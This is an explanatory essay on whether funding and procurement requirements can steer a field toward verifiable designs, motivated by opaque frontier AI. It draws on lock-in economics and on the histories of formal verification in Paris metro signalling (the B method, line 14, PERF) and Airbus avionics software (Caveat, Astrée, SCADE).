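# Can deliberate funding steer a field toward a less capable but more verifiable paradigm?

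## What it means to steer a field toward verifiable designs

Engineers can usually build the same thing in several ways, some easier to analyse than others. A design is verifiable if people can establish its important properties by proof or exhaustive analysis, rather than only by testing samples of its behaviour. Verifiable designs often run slower, cost more, are less flexible or take years longer to develop. Governments, customers and research funders have still tried several times to move a whole field toward them, in rail, aircraft software, operating systems, programming languages and nuclear power.

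The same question now arises for AI because of how developers build the leading systems. They train a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) with an automatic procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and nobody writes down the rules that the finished model follows. Developers can test the model, monitor it in use and look for patterns in the numbers, but they cannot yet prove much about what it will do on untried inputs. Some researchers and funders therefore want systems designed to make such proofs possible, even if the early versions are less capable. Whether funding can bring about this shift is largely an economic question, and the history of older technologies offers some evidence.

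### A proof and a test of the same small program

A program might compute a number's distance from zero by returning the input x if x is zero or more, and −x otherwise. The machine running it stores whole numbers from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, and a result above that range wraps round to the bottom.

A proof needs a specification, a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. For a program that computes the absolute value of a 32-bit integer x, the specification could be that the result is zero or more for every input. If x is zero or more, the program returns x and the claim holds. If x is negative, the program returns −x, which is positive provided the machine can store it. For x = −2,147,483,648 it cannot, because the answer is one larger than the largest number available, so the result wraps round and comes out negative. The attempted proof fails on exactly the input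 that triggers the bug. One repair is to return 2,147,483,647 in that case, after which a proof in three cases covers all 4,294,967,296 inputs. Formal verification is a proof of this sort in which a computer checks every step against the specification.

If a tester runs the unrepaired program on a million random inputs, the chance of hitting the bad one is about 1 in 4,300, so all million tests will almost certainly pass. That is good evidence that failures are rare on random inputs, but it is no evidence that there are none, and it offers little assurance if an attacker chooses the input. For this program, the tester could try all 4.3 billion inputs, which takes seconds and is as good as a proof. If the program took two such inputs, trying every pair at a billion a second would take about 585 years. The number of texts a user can type into a language model is vastly larger still.

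The proof has its own weakness, because a program that returns 0 for every input also satisfies the specification. A stricter specification ("the result equals the distance from zero") rules that program out, but the repaired program violates it for one input, so somebody has to think of that exception and write it into the specification. This is manageable for arithmetic, but it is far from clear how to write a specification for "do not mislead the user".

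The repaired program makes one more comparison each time it runs, and its author spends an hour on the proof. Both are small examples of a capability penalty, which is what a verifiable design gives up against the best alternative in performance, cost, flexibility or speed of development. The penalty can be zero or negative, since an hour of proof may save a week of searching for the fault after delivery. It also depends on when the proving starts. After-the-fact verification means proving properties of a system that was built without planning for proof. This is easy for a few lines of code, but for a large system it can mean reconstructing design reasons that nobody recorded.

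### What the proof is about

People apply the word "verified" to quite different things. Before anyone runs the repaired program, it has a proof about the system that covers everything the program will ever return.

If a program of unknown quality reports that 8,633 is 89 times 97, anyone can confirm it by multiplying the two numbers. This is a proof about an output. It shows that the answer is right, however the program found it, but not that the next answer will be. The great advantage of this approach is that the program can be completely opaque, as long as a small, trustworthy checker can judge each result. It works well for factors, mathematical theorems and computer code that comes with its own proof. It helps much less with medical advice or a business plan, where no such checker exists.

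"Verifiable" can also mean that a design is simple enough for people to inspect. Simplicity usually makes proof easier but doesn't replace it. The faulty program above has only two rules, and most readers would have approved it. A funder of "verifiable AI" could be paying for any of these, and it is easy to report progress on one as progress on another.

### The levers

Supply-side funding pays for research, tools and prototypes, but doesn't require anyone to use them. Grants pay people to work on the verifiable design. Funding for proof checkers, compilers and libraries saves work for everyone who comes later, so it is a direct way to reduce the capability penalty.

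A demand-side requirement makes buyers or builders use a verifiable design. A large customer can make it a condition of purchase, a licensing authority can refuse to let a plant or an aircraft operate without evidence that the design has been verified, and a legislature can impose the duty on everyone. A voluntary technical standard is little more than advice until a customer, licensing authority or court relies on it, and then it works as a requirement. These requirements create a market for verifiable designs, but they cannot by themselves produce the tools needed to build them, and suppliers who lack those tools will ask for exemptions.

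Law can also steer a field by banning the rival technology. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, surveys past bans and finds that none was completely effective, but that they tend to work when the technology needs large, visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single body makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when the technology is cheap to develop in secret and the incentives to have it are strong.

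That difficulty is the starting point for a broader idea, differential technological development. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) argued that nations probably cannot stop a technology with large commercial potential, but can affect how fast different technologies arrive and in what order. He concluded that they should try to slow the dangerous ones and speed up those that reduce the danger. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) divide the risk-reducing technologies into safety technologies, defensive technologies and substitutes. A verifiable design that does the job of an opaque one is a substitute, which is a demanding case because it has to win users away from something that already works.

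### Why an early push is cheap and a late one dear

Lock-in occurs when an early lead in use, skills and tools keeps a technology dominant, even if a rival might have been better. The standard model comes from the economist Brian Arthur, whose *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) studies technologies that improve as more people adopt them. An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), describes the full mechanism.

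Two technologies compete for buyers who arrive one at a time, in random order. There are two types of buyer, equally common, and each type has a natural preference for a different technology. Each buyer takes whatever pays best on the day and keeps it. The payoff has a fixed part, which reflects taste, and a part that grows with the number of earlier adopters. Let A be an opaque but capable design and B a verifiable one, with invented payoffs:

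| | Design A (opaque) | Design B (verifiable) |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer who wants performance | 10 + 2 for each earlier buyer of A | 5 + 2 for each earlier buyer of B |
| Buyer who wants assurance | 5 + 2 for each earlier buyer of A | 10 + 2 for each earlier buyer of B |

At first, buyers of each type choose the design they prefer, so the lead changes at random, as if each choice were a coin toss. But once either design leads by three, its bonus of 6 outweighs the taste difference of 5. Every later buyer then chooses the leader, and the lead keeps growing. With these payoffs, each design starts with an even chance of winning, and the first buyer's choice raises the chosen design's chance to two in three.

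Suppose a funder wants B to win and acts at the start. Assurance buyers choose B anyway. A performance buyer must be paid just over 5 when the designs are level, just over 3 when B leads by one, and just over 1 when B leads by two. The funder can stop paying once B leads by three, so the whole campaign costs about 9 at worst and 4.5 on average.

If the funder waits until A leads by twenty, even an assurance buyer needs a subsidy of 35 to choose B, and a performance buyer needs 45. An offer of 10 per buyer changes nobody's decision, however long it lasts. To shift the market to B, all of the next twenty-three buyers must choose it, which costs the funder about 427 on average, or 95 times as much as acting early. At a lead of forty, the average cost is about 1,650. Arthur likewise concluded, in general terms, that small subsidies will not revive the excluded technology, while large ones will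 tip the market and drive out the dominant one.

In the model, the better technology can lose. In an example from the 1989 paper, the first adopter would get 10 from one technology and 4 from the other, so everyone picks the first, although the second would give higher returns after thirty adoptions. The usual industrial example is the light-water nuclear reactor, whose dominance Cowan (1990) traced to a head start from its use in US Navy submarines.

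Liebowitz and Margolis raise a serious objection to this argument in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. They accept that early choices have lasting effects but deny that these usually amount to a mistake anyone could have corrected. For a mistake to be correctable, someone must have known at the time that the rival was better and failed to profit from knowing it. The technologies in Arthur's model have no owners, but a real owner can sell at a loss to early adopters and recover the money later, and the owner of the technology with the larger eventual payoff can afford to bid more. In their reworking of Arthur's example with a hundred adopters, the owner of the slow starter could profitably spend up to 2,090 on inducements, against 1,450 for the owner of the early favourite. They also re-examined the defeat of Sony's Betamax video format by VHS, a popular example of lock-in, and found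 that VHS offered longer recording times, which buyers wanted.

The objection is strongest where buyers get the benefit themselves, but part of the value of a provably safe train or reactor goes to people who never bought one, and the owner cannot charge them for it. So there is still a case for outside funding of such designs, though the Betamax history is a good reason to check whether a verifiable design that lost was simply worse. Timing is also a problem, because steering a field takes the least money when it is young, and funders then know least about which design deserves support.

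### When a temporary subsidy is enough

Arthur modeled buyers choosing among products, but funders of research want to know whether scientists who are paid to change direction will keep to the new one after the money ends. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues answered this question for clean and dirty energy in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012). In their model, each scientist works on whichever technology promises more profit, and every advance builds on earlier advances in the same technology.

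Whether funding can steer a field depends on the elasticity of substitution (ε), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ε is above 1, the two are substitutes, and research goes to whichever is already more advanced. Without a subsidy, all scientists work on the dirty technology if it has a head start. A large enough subsidy for clean research moves them to the clean technology, and once that technology has caught up enough, they stay even after the subsidy ends.

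A special case of their formulas illustrates the size of the task. It assumes that ε is 2.5, that machines' share in production is one third, and that a year of concentrated research improves either technology by 10 per cent. If the dirty technology starts out twice as productive, the subsidy must at first double the profits from clean research, and it must run for 8 years. If the dirty technology starts out ten times as productive, the subsidy must at first raise those profits tenfold, and it must run for 25 years. Delay therefore raises the cost of the subsidy, in addition to causing more pollution. If clean research yields only 5 per cent a year, even the twofold gap takes 29 years to overcome, because the clean technology must then pull well ahead before it can keep scientists without a subsidy.

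Redirecting research also does not always end the harm. Dirty production stops growing only if clean and dirty inputs are strong substitutes, which in this special case means an elasticity of substitution (ε) of at least 1.5. Between 1 and 1.5, scientists move for good, but dirty output keeps rising and only permanent regulation averts disaster. Below 1, the inputs are complements, and a temporary subsidy has no lasting effect on where scientists work. Even with strong substitutes, Acemoglu and colleagues found that the best policy combines research subsidies, which act on supply, with a carbon tax, which acts on demand.

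The premise that incentives can steer innovation has decent support. *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, 2022) reports ample evidence that innovation responds to higher energy prices, for example. The directed technical change model assumes that scientists can switch fields freely, an assumption that *Can adjustment costs in research derail the transition to green growth?* (Nowzohour, 2021) relaxes.

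This result must be applied to verifiable designs with care, because a verifiable system may never do everything that an opaque one does, whereas a kilowatt-hour is the same whatever produced it. A larger and more permanent capability penalty makes the two kinds of system weaker substitutes and reduces what a temporary push can achieve. If people mostly use verified components as guards around an opaque system, the two are closer to complements. Developers would then have their own reasons to pay for better guards, and the opaque system would continue to grow.

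### How to judge a historical case

Steering a field means getting builders outside the funded programme to adopt a design for new systems and to keep doing so after the money or the mandate ends. A working prototype doesn't show that this has happened. The design's share of new projects is more informative than its share of all systems in use, because the installed base (the existing systems, code, plants and trained people tied to the current technology) can hide a change for decades.

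A case is also more informative if the verifiable design was less capable when the builders chose it. If the design was already cheaper or faster for its users, they needed little steering, and the case is weak evidence about whether people can be persuaded to accept less performance for more assurance. Capability penalties also shrink over time, so a design that appears to have none today may have lost its penalty only because someone paid for twenty years of work on tools.

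The hardest part is showing that funding caused the shift, because it often arrives together with a new regulation, a shocking accident or a fall in the price of computing, any of which might have produced the shift on its own. The most useful evidence is a comparison with a similar country, company or product that faced the same pressures without the funding, or with a field that went back to its old habits when a requirement lapsed. Without such a comparison, the order of events and the reasons that builders gave at the time are about the best evidence available, and they support only a tentative answer.

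## The Paris metro and the B method

Formally verified software has helped to control trains in Paris since 1989. The customer was RATP, the state-owned company that runs the metro. RATP paid for proof tools and required the use of a proof method in one large contract, but later lost the legal right to impose that requirement again. Its history therefore allows a rough comparison of funding and contract requirements as ways to promote formal verification.

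### SACEM and the faults that testing missed

In the early 1980s, RER line A was the most overloaded line in the Paris network, with trains running 2 minutes 30 seconds apart. Cutting the gap to 2 minutes would let the line carry 25 per cent more passengers and save the cost of building another one. RATP and the national railway, SNCF, ordered a system called SACEM to do this. A computer on each train compares the train's speed and position with a safe limit, and applies the emergency brake if the train exceeds it. No earlier French railway system had given software such a role in safety.

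The best independent account is *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993), which draws on interviews with both the builders and RATP in 1992. GEC Alsthom (now Alstom) led the consortium that built SACEM, with Matra Transport as a partner. The idea of using proof came from a manager at GEC Alsthom, who thought nobody could test such a system exhaustively. RATP was somewhat sceptical at first.

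The engineers took their method from the computer scientist Tony Hoare. For each procedure, they wrote down what had to be true before it ran and what would be true afterwards, then proved that the code led from one to the other. They found bugs this way, some of them safety-critical, but the work was very cumbersome. RATP then asked for a check on the proofs. A team of ten rewrote the specification from the top down in an early version of the B method, devised by the French computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial. They compared it with the existing proofs and found fifteen to twenty differences.

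RATP's engineers have since given different counts of the dangerous faults. *Formal methods for Safety Assessment of Critical Software at RATP* (Dmitrieva, 2014) reports 10 unsafe bugs that the test-based process missed. *HLL Tutorial by RATP* (Blanc and Ordioni, 2019) reports more than 10 unsafe scenarios, and *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017) reports about 20. The highest figure may include some harmless differences between the two specifications. All three give at least ten dangerous faults, which the engineers corrected before the full service began in 1989.

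The code was verified after it was written, which was expensive. Craigen and colleagues report 120,000 hours of formal work for about 9,000 lines of verified code, or roughly 13 hours a line, and the builders saved nothing on testing. RATP could accept the cost because the alternative was a new railway line.

### Tools first, then a contract condition

GEC Alsthom, one of the two suppliers that later mattered most, moved to B because of what it learned on SACEM, without waiting for anyone to demand more proof. By 1992 it had used B on a speed-control system for SNCF and on all the software for a train-protection system in Calcutta. On the SNCF system, it dropped part of the proof to meet deadlines. The company told Craigen and colleagues that it saw formal methods as a safety argument in export markets.

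RATP wanted sturdier tools than the prototype Alsthom and Abrial had developed. It began funding an industrial version, Atelier B, in 1993, according to Bonvoisin's earlier paper of the same title (2016). Atelier B generates the theorems a B project requires and helps engineers prove them. *The big picture* (2021), a presentation from the toolkit's maker, puts the programme's cost at €3 million over five years, shared between RATP, SNCF and the transport research institute INRETS.

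The contract condition applied to Météor, the project for line 14, RATP's first driverless line. RATP required Matra to develop the safety software in B. Bonvoisin dates this requirement to 1995, while Dmitrieva places it only in the 1990s. Matra had some warning, since Patrick Behm, one of the engineers who later described the Météor software, presented a paper on formal methods for railway safety software in November 1993. The year 1995 is therefore best read as when the requirement took effect in development. Either way, RATP was already paying for the tools when it made Matra use them.

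### How the B method works

In B, engineers write the proof and the program together. A much simplified example is a metro line divided into numbered blocks, each with room for one train.

The engineers start with an abstract model, which describes the system as sets and ignores how a computer would store them. Here one set, "occupied", contains the blocks that have a train in them, and another, "open", contains the blocks that the next train may enter. The engineers add an invariant, a statement that must always hold, which says that no block is in both sets. They also define operations, such as one that adds block 7 to "occupied" and removes it from "open" when a train enters that block.

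For each operation, the tool generates proof obligations, which are small theorems to prove. The main one is that if the invariant holds before the operation, it also holds afterwards. If an engineer forgets to remove block 7 from "open", the block ends up in both sets and the obligation is false. The attempt to prove it fails, which exposes the mistake before any code exists.

The engineers then refine the model, replacing it with one closer to a program. The two sets might become a list with one entry per block: 0 for closed, 1 for open and 2 for occupied. The engineers state how the versions correspond (a block is in "occupied" exactly when its entry is 2), and new obligations require each operation on the list to do only what the abstract operation allowed. A further refinement might turn "find the nearest occupied block ahead" into a loop that checks the entries one by one. The engineers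 must then prove that the loop stops, never reads past the end of the list and finds the right block.

They continue until the model contains only simple instructions with direct equivalents in an ordinary programming language. A translator then generates the code, which for line 14 was in Ada, a language the US Department of Defense had sponsored. A chain of proofs connects the last model to the first, so there is little reason to test procedures one by one. The proofs do not show that the first model describes what the railway needs, and they do not cover faults in the translator or the computer.

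### What line 14's software gave up

B could not describe several processes running at once or the passage of real time, so Matra wrote the safety software as a single task that nothing can interrupt. Every 360 milliseconds, the task reads its inputs, computes its outputs and sends them.

The drawback is a slower reaction. A message that arrives just after a cycle starts waits for the next one, and the response may come only at the end of that cycle, up to 720 milliseconds after the message. A train at 80 km/h travels 16 metres in that time, and the safety margins have to allow for it. This delay matters little on a metro. Line 14 runs trains as little as 85 seconds apart, according to Blanc and Ordioni, which is closer than SACEM allowed on line A. The same delay could matter a great deal in a system that has to react within a few milliseconds.

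Matra also kept non-critical functions in separate software. The proved software calculates how far and how fast a train may go, while unproved software chooses where it stops in a station. An error in the unproved software might leave the doors in the wrong place, but the proved software would still keep the train within its limits. This division kept the proof manageable, and was possible because the designers could identify exactly which functions safety depended on.

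### The proof effort and the value of a better prover

Behm, Benoît and colleagues reported the builders' results in *Météor* (1999). The safety software took 115,000 lines of B, which the translator turned into 86,000 lines of Ada. (Some accounts give 150,000 lines of Ada, which includes the data describing the metro line.) The tool produced 27,800 proof obligations, which the builders called lemmas. It proved most automatically and left 2,254, or about 8 per cent, for engineers to prove interactively.

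That share depended heavily on the quality of the automatic prover. An early version could prove 35 per cent of the lemmas, which would have left people to prove 19,500 of the roughly 30,000 expected. Improvements raised the automatic share to 80 per cent, which cut the expected number of manual proofs to 6,000. By the end, the automatic share was about 92 per cent.

The labour involved can be estimated from figures that Mentré (2014), in *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, collected for line 14 and for the later airport shuttle at Roissy:

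| | Line 14 (1998) | Roissy shuttle (2006) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of Ada | 86,000 | 158,000 |
| Proof obligations | 27,800 | 43,610 |
| Share proved interactively | 8.1% | 3.3% |
| Person-months of interactive proof | 7.1 | 4.6 |

The figures for both projects work out to about 315 interactive proofs per person-month, or fifteen per working day. The rates match so closely that the person-months were probably calculated from a standard rate, not taken from timesheets. At that rate, 19,500 proofs would have taken 62 person-months, 6,000 would have taken 19, and the final 2,254 took 7. This comparison probably overstates the work saved, because an automatic prover proves the easy lemmas first and leaves the hard ones to people.

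Even so, the sums help explain why a customer had to pay for the tools. If a person-month cost €10,000 (an assumed figure), going from 62 to 7 saved €550,000, less than a fifth of the €3 million tool programme. Matra would have lost money if it had paid for the programme for line 14 alone. The investment made sense for RATP and SNCF because they expected to buy many such systems. The Roissy figures support this, since the software was almost twice as large as line 14's but needed less manual proof.

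Proof was also a fairly small part of the work. Siemens used B on the Canarsie line in New York, in a project that finished around 2006. According to Mentré's figures, half of the effort, 28 person-months, went into writing the software requirements in formal terms, while refinement, interactive proof and functional testing took 9 person-months each.

### How good the line 14 software was

Behm and colleagues reported that once the proof was complete, functional tests, integration tests and tests on the track found no bugs in the software. They also said the project stayed within its budget. Line 14 opened in 1998, and in 2016 Bonvoisin wrote that the software had never needed modification. In 2021 Atelier B still listed it as version 1.0 with no bugs detected.

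In these accounts, the builder, the customer and the tool vendor describe their own success. The work of RATP's separate validation team provides a useful check on them. The team ran more than 5,000 tests, using methods different from Matra's. *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software* (Boulanger and Gallardo, 2000) reports that during development the team raised 400 safety criticisms of the specifications and found 110 anomalies in the safety software, across three versions of three applications. The builders corrected all the safety-critical anomalies before the final release.

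The two accounts are compatible if "no bugs" means none after the last proof. Boulanger and Gallardo do not say how many of the 110 anomalies were in code that Matra had already proved, which would be the most informative number. The 400 criticisms are easier to interpret because they concern the specifications, and a proof cannot show that a specification is right. The team also found many errors in the data on track layout and trains, which the proofs assumed were correct. People had to find these problems by other means, so line 14's good record is due to both the proofs and a sceptical customer with its own laboratory.

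Nobody built a second line 14 by conventional methods, so the capability penalty, measured in cost, is uncertain. The closest thing to a comparison is the judgement of the Siemens team on the Canarsie line. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team first regarded the formal method as an extra burden, but concluded that the total cost, from specification to certification, was lower than with conventional development. If the team was right, the formal method offered a saving rather than a penalty by the mid-2000s, after a decade of spending on tools and training.

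### How procurement law removed the requirement

At the start of the 2000s, RATP began to renew much of its network and wanted proof in the new contracts as well. Only two signalling suppliers used B: Alstom, and Siemens, which had taken over Matra's transport business. Dmitrieva explains that European procurement law forbids tenders that favour particular suppliers, and that requiring formal methods would have favoured some suppliers over others.

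RATP's engineers give different accounts of what followed. According to Bonvoisin, RATP could not insist on B, so its tenders asked for B or another method with "equivalent proving capacity", which the bidder had to demonstrate. Blanc and Ordioni quote the same clause but say that it "had to be removed". Dmitrieva wrote in 2014 that RATP could only encourage proof. These accounts are consistent if RATP first softened its demand to "B or equivalent" and later had to drop that wording too. The removal is more surprising than the softening, because the clause required a level of proof but left the method open. It apparently still counted as favouritism because so few suppliers could meet it.

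EN 50128, the European standard for railway software dating from 2001, did not require formal methods, even for the most safety-critical software. Ter Beek and colleagues call them "mandatory" for such software in one passage and "strongly recommended" in another, but the correct term is "highly recommended", as Bonvoisin writes. He points out that the standard also allowed processes based entirely on testing, and suppliers went on using them. If the standard had made proof compulsory, RATP could simply have cited it in its tenders. EN 50716, which succeeded EN 50128, keeps the recommendation.

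Without the requirement, the companies that had learned B kept using it, but the others did not take it up. Ansaldo and Thales built their systems with SCADE, a modelling tool also common in aircraft software, or with Petri nets, a type of diagram for processes. Both give precise models but no proof of safety. Bonvoisin's slides list six train-control components that entered use in Paris between 2010 and 2014, three built with B and three with SCADE. All four projects on the list for computer-based interlockings, which control points and signals, used Petri nets. No supplier had built an interlocking in B, and RATP tried the language itself and found it too far from what signalling engineers knew.

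### Proving the suppliers' code after the fact

RATP responded by making proof possible for software that suppliers had written in their own way. It commissioned a toolkit, Prover Certifier, from Prover Technology and gave it to Ansaldo for line 3 and to Thales for the interlockings of lines 1, 4, 8 and 12. Neither supplier had to change how it developed its software. From 2010 RATP also did such proofs itself, under the name PERF (Proof Executed over a Retro-engineered Formal model).

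In PERF, a translator converts the supplier's models or source code into equations that give the value of every variable in the next cycle. Engineers then write safety properties, such as Dmitrieva's example that the system must never command a set of points to move while a train is standing on it. A proof engine tries to prove that each property holds when the system starts, and that if it holds in one cycle, it holds in the next.

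Blanc and Ordioni illustrate this with a counter that starts at 0, goes up by one each cycle and returns to 0 after 10. The property "the counter is between 0 and 10" holds at the start. If it holds now, the next value is either 0 or one more than a number below 10, so it holds in the next cycle too, and therefore always.

The method can fail to prove a property that is true. The counter never reaches 12, but the engine cannot prove this directly, because 11 satisfies "not 12" and the cycle after 11 would give 12. The engine cannot rule out 11 until an engineer supplies the earlier result as a lemma. Finding such lemmas in a program with thousands of variables takes skill, and Blanc and Ordioni warn that proofs can be long or inconclusive. They also say that the translators are hard to use on handwritten C and Ada. PERF works best on code generated from models like SCADE's, which already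 run in simple repeated cycles. Verifying software after it was written therefore still depended on suppliers having chosen a design that was fairly easy to analyse.

Bonvoisin reports that every use of PERF revealed unsafe bugs that the earlier validation had missed, in time to fix them before the system entered service. He gives no counts, but the finding matches the experience with SACEM two decades earlier, even though suppliers by then had a mature standard to follow.

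He also claims that replacing validation tests with after-the-fact proof cut the total validation workload by roughly 25 per cent. The first use on a project costs about as much as conventional methods, because engineers have to adapt the tools to the supplier's way of working. The savings come later, when the supplier changes the software and RATP can rerun the proofs at little cost. The 25 per cent estimate is plausible, but Bonvoisin had a stake in the result as head of the RATP division responsible for this kind of safety work, and he published no project accounts with it.

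PERF made the trains safer but also took away a reason for suppliers to change. A company that might have had to learn B to win a contract could now keep its existing process and let RATP look for the remaining faults.

### Where B stands in 2026

B remains an important method in railways. Alstom's Urbalis 400, a train-control product that grew out of this work, runs on more than 100 lines worldwide, according to ter Beek and colleagues, one of whom works for Clearsy, the maker of Atelier B. Most of those lines belong to customers other than RATP. If success means that builders continue after the mandate ends, RATP succeeded with the two suppliers that had worked on SACEM. For interlockings, though, the industry mostly relies on model checking, a family of automatic techniques that includes those used in PERF.

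The fastest-growing use of B today is checking data. Every line has its own file of track layouts, speed limits and routes, and an error in that file can make correct software unsafe. Engineers write the rules for the data in B, and a tool checks the file against them. Siemens first tried this on data with three deliberate errors, and the tool found four errors. Ter Beek and colleagues describe such checks as standard practice in railway projects worldwide. The checks spread easily because a supplier can adopt them without redesigning anything.

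Outside rail, industrial use of B for writing software has declined in recent years. Ter Beek and colleagues attribute this to the expertise B demands and the cost of proving every obligation. They expect language models to reduce the need for experts by drafting formal requirements from engineers' prose, while existing proof tools would still provide assurance.

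## Formal verification in aircraft software

A government regulator must approve a new aircraft design before it can carry passengers. Civil aviation regulators have never required formal verification, unlike RATP, which required it for line 14, but they decide what evidence counts. Whether proof was worth its cost therefore depended largely on whether it could replace tests a manufacturer would otherwise have had to run.

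### What regulators ask for

Certification starts with the aircraft's functions. Engineers work out what would happen if each one failed, and the severity of the failure sets the assurance level of the software behind that function. Level A is for software whose failure could cause a crash. A level C failure is "major", meaning it reduces safety margins or noticeably adds to the crew's workload. A level E failure has no effect on safety.

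DO-178B, a joint US and European standard from 1992, set out what manufacturers had to show at each level. Engineers break the high-level requirements into low-level ones, which state what each function in the code must compute. They then write the code and check each step against the one before. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, 2009) explains that DO-178B emphasises the quality of this process because ordinary verification cannot prove that software has no errors.

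People review the requirements and the source code, but under DO-178B they check the compiled program by running it. They must then measure how much of the code their tests exercised. At level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations of true and false, but eleven well-chosen tests can be enough to show this.

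Tests that achieve full coverage can still miss a fault. In the faulty absolute-value program, tests with 5 and −5 run all the code, and both pass. The standard also requires tests with abnormal inputs, so a careful tester would probably try the extreme value that triggers the bug, but coverage would be 100 per cent with or without that test.

Verifying aircraft software is expensive. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, report that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development work. Verification also seems effective, because they knew of no deaths since 1992 attributed to software that failed to meet its requirements. On the Paris metro, testing had missed dangerous faults in SACEM, but proof appealed to aircraft makers mainly because it might cost less. The requirements themselves are less reliable. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes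 of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software acted on a single faulty sensor, as its designers had specified, so a proof against that specification would have succeeded.

Under DO-178B, a proof often could not replace tests, because the standard treated proof as a supplement to testing. If testing a function takes ten hours and proving it correct takes six (invented figures), the proof saves four hours when it replaces the tests but adds six when the tests are still required.

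### Proof in place of unit tests at Airbus

Airbus solved this problem by negotiating with the regulators. Since 2002 it has used Caveat, a tool from the French atomic energy commission (CEA), to prove individual functions written in C. Airbus calls this "unit proof" because it replaces unit tests of those functions.

During design, an engineer writes the low-level requirements in logic, in the same before-and-after style as on SACEM. For example, a function might limit a rudder command to 25 degrees either way, so one requirement is that the output always lies between −25 and 25. The code returns 25 for inputs above 25, −25 for inputs below −25, and otherwise the input itself. Caveat works backwards from the requirement through each of these three paths and calculates what must be true at the start for the requirement to hold. If the programmer typed −52 instead of −25 in the second comparison,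 an input of −40 would pass through unchanged. The third path would then be correct only if every number from −52 to 25 were at least −25, which is false, so the proof fails.

Airbus first used the method on part of the A380's software, and later on the A400M military transport and the A350. Regulators accepted it as an alternative way of complying with DO-178B. Their main concern was coverage, since a proof does not execute code and so gives no coverage figure. Airbus had to use both proof and review to show that its requirements described everything the code could do.

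Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris write in *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software* that Airbus introduced the method "quietly", changing only the design phase and the unit checks. This made the method easier to adopt but limited what Airbus proved. Caveat examines one function at a time, and in 2009 Souyris and colleagues knew of no cost-effective way to prove that a whole avionics program met its requirements. Airbus continued to test how the functions worked together.

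Airbus had other reasons to keep testing. The proof covers the C code, but the aircraft runs the compiled version, so engineers also have to analyse the compiler's output. Flight-control computers are mostly new for each aircraft, and testing the software helps expose hardware defects. Caveat itself had to pass tests before Airbus could rely on it, so engineers ran it on a set of representative cases and checked that it gave the expected answers.

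Moy and Ledinot, whose co-authors include an Airbus engineer, say that unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because engineers can rerun the proofs after changing the code. They give no figures for Airbus, but the company chose to use the method on three successive aircraft, which is better evidence that it was worthwhile.

### How Astrée covers every execution

Unit proof depends on written requirements for every function. The Astrée analyser doesn't need them because it checks for errors that no program should contain, such as division by zero, arithmetic overflow or reading past the end of an array. Researchers at the École normale supérieure in Paris built it using a technique called abstract interpretation, which calculates with ranges of values instead of single values.

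Suppose a sensor reports a whole number from 0 to 1,000, and the program adds 20 and divides 5,000 by the result. The analyser does the calculation once for the whole range and finds that the divisor lies between 20 and 1,020, so the program cannot divide by zero for any of the 1,001 readings.

A control program repeats the same steps throughout a flight, so the analyser also needs ranges that hold after any number of cycles. Suppose the program halves a stored value in each cycle and adds an input between −10 and 10. Starting from 0, the range grows to ±10, ±15, ±17.5 and so on. The analyser avoids computing every cycle by trying a wider range, such as ±100. One more cycle turns any value in that range into one within ±60, so the stored value can never leave ±100.

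The calculated range contains every value that can occur, but it may also contain some that cannot. If the program copies x into y and then divides by x − y + 1, the divisor is always 1. An analyser that records only that x and y both lie between 0 and 10 calculates a range of −9 to 11 for the divisor. That range includes zero, so the analyser raises a false alarm. It can avoid this by also recording the limits on x − y, but a program with 10,000 variables has about 50 million such pairs to track.

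In *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (2003), Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues describe how they made the method practical. Their analyser tracks such limits only within small groups of variables that appear together in the code, about 2,600 groups in one program. They tuned it on software that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so nearly every alarm had to be false. They traced the alarms to their causes and added new kinds of range where needed, including one for the digital filters common in control software.

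Blanchet and colleagues reduced false alarms on their main program, which had 132,000 lines of C, from 1,200 to 11, and to 3 on some versions. The analysis took 1 hour 40 minutes, or 40 minutes when it reused results from an earlier run. The low count matters because people have to investigate every alarm. The researchers estimated that a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent on a few hundred thousand lines would take several person-years to investigate.

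Later versions of Astrée handled larger programs. *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (Miné, 2012) reports that Astrée reached zero false alarms on Airbus control software of up to a million lines, in a few hours on an ordinary server. Such a result proves that the whole program is free of certain run-time errors, but it would not show that the software moves the rudder the right way.

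### SCADE and the cost of restricted code

Astrée's precision depends on how engineers produce the code. For its large control programs, Airbus uses SCADE, a commercial tool that grew out of French research on the language Lustre. Control engineers draw block diagrams, and a generator turns them into C. The program runs in a fixed, repeating cycle, much like the software on line 14. It has no recursion (functions that call themselves) and does not allocate extra memory while running.

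SCADE's code generator is also qualified, which means its maker has given regulators evidence that the C code matches the diagram. Aircraft makers can then concentrate on verifying the diagram and skip many of the checks on the C code. Qualifying a generator is harder than qualifying a checker like Caveat, because a faulty generator can add errors to the aircraft's software, while a faulty checker can only miss errors that are already there. But the supplier does most of this work once and can spread the cost over many customers.

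The restrictions require designers to fix the maximum amount of data in advance and to reserve enough processor time for the slowest possible case. Airbus calculates that time with an analyser called aiT, which gives a safe upper limit and so tends to overestimate. If a task usually takes 4 milliseconds but the limit is 9, the schedule must allow for 9, and the processor is often idle.

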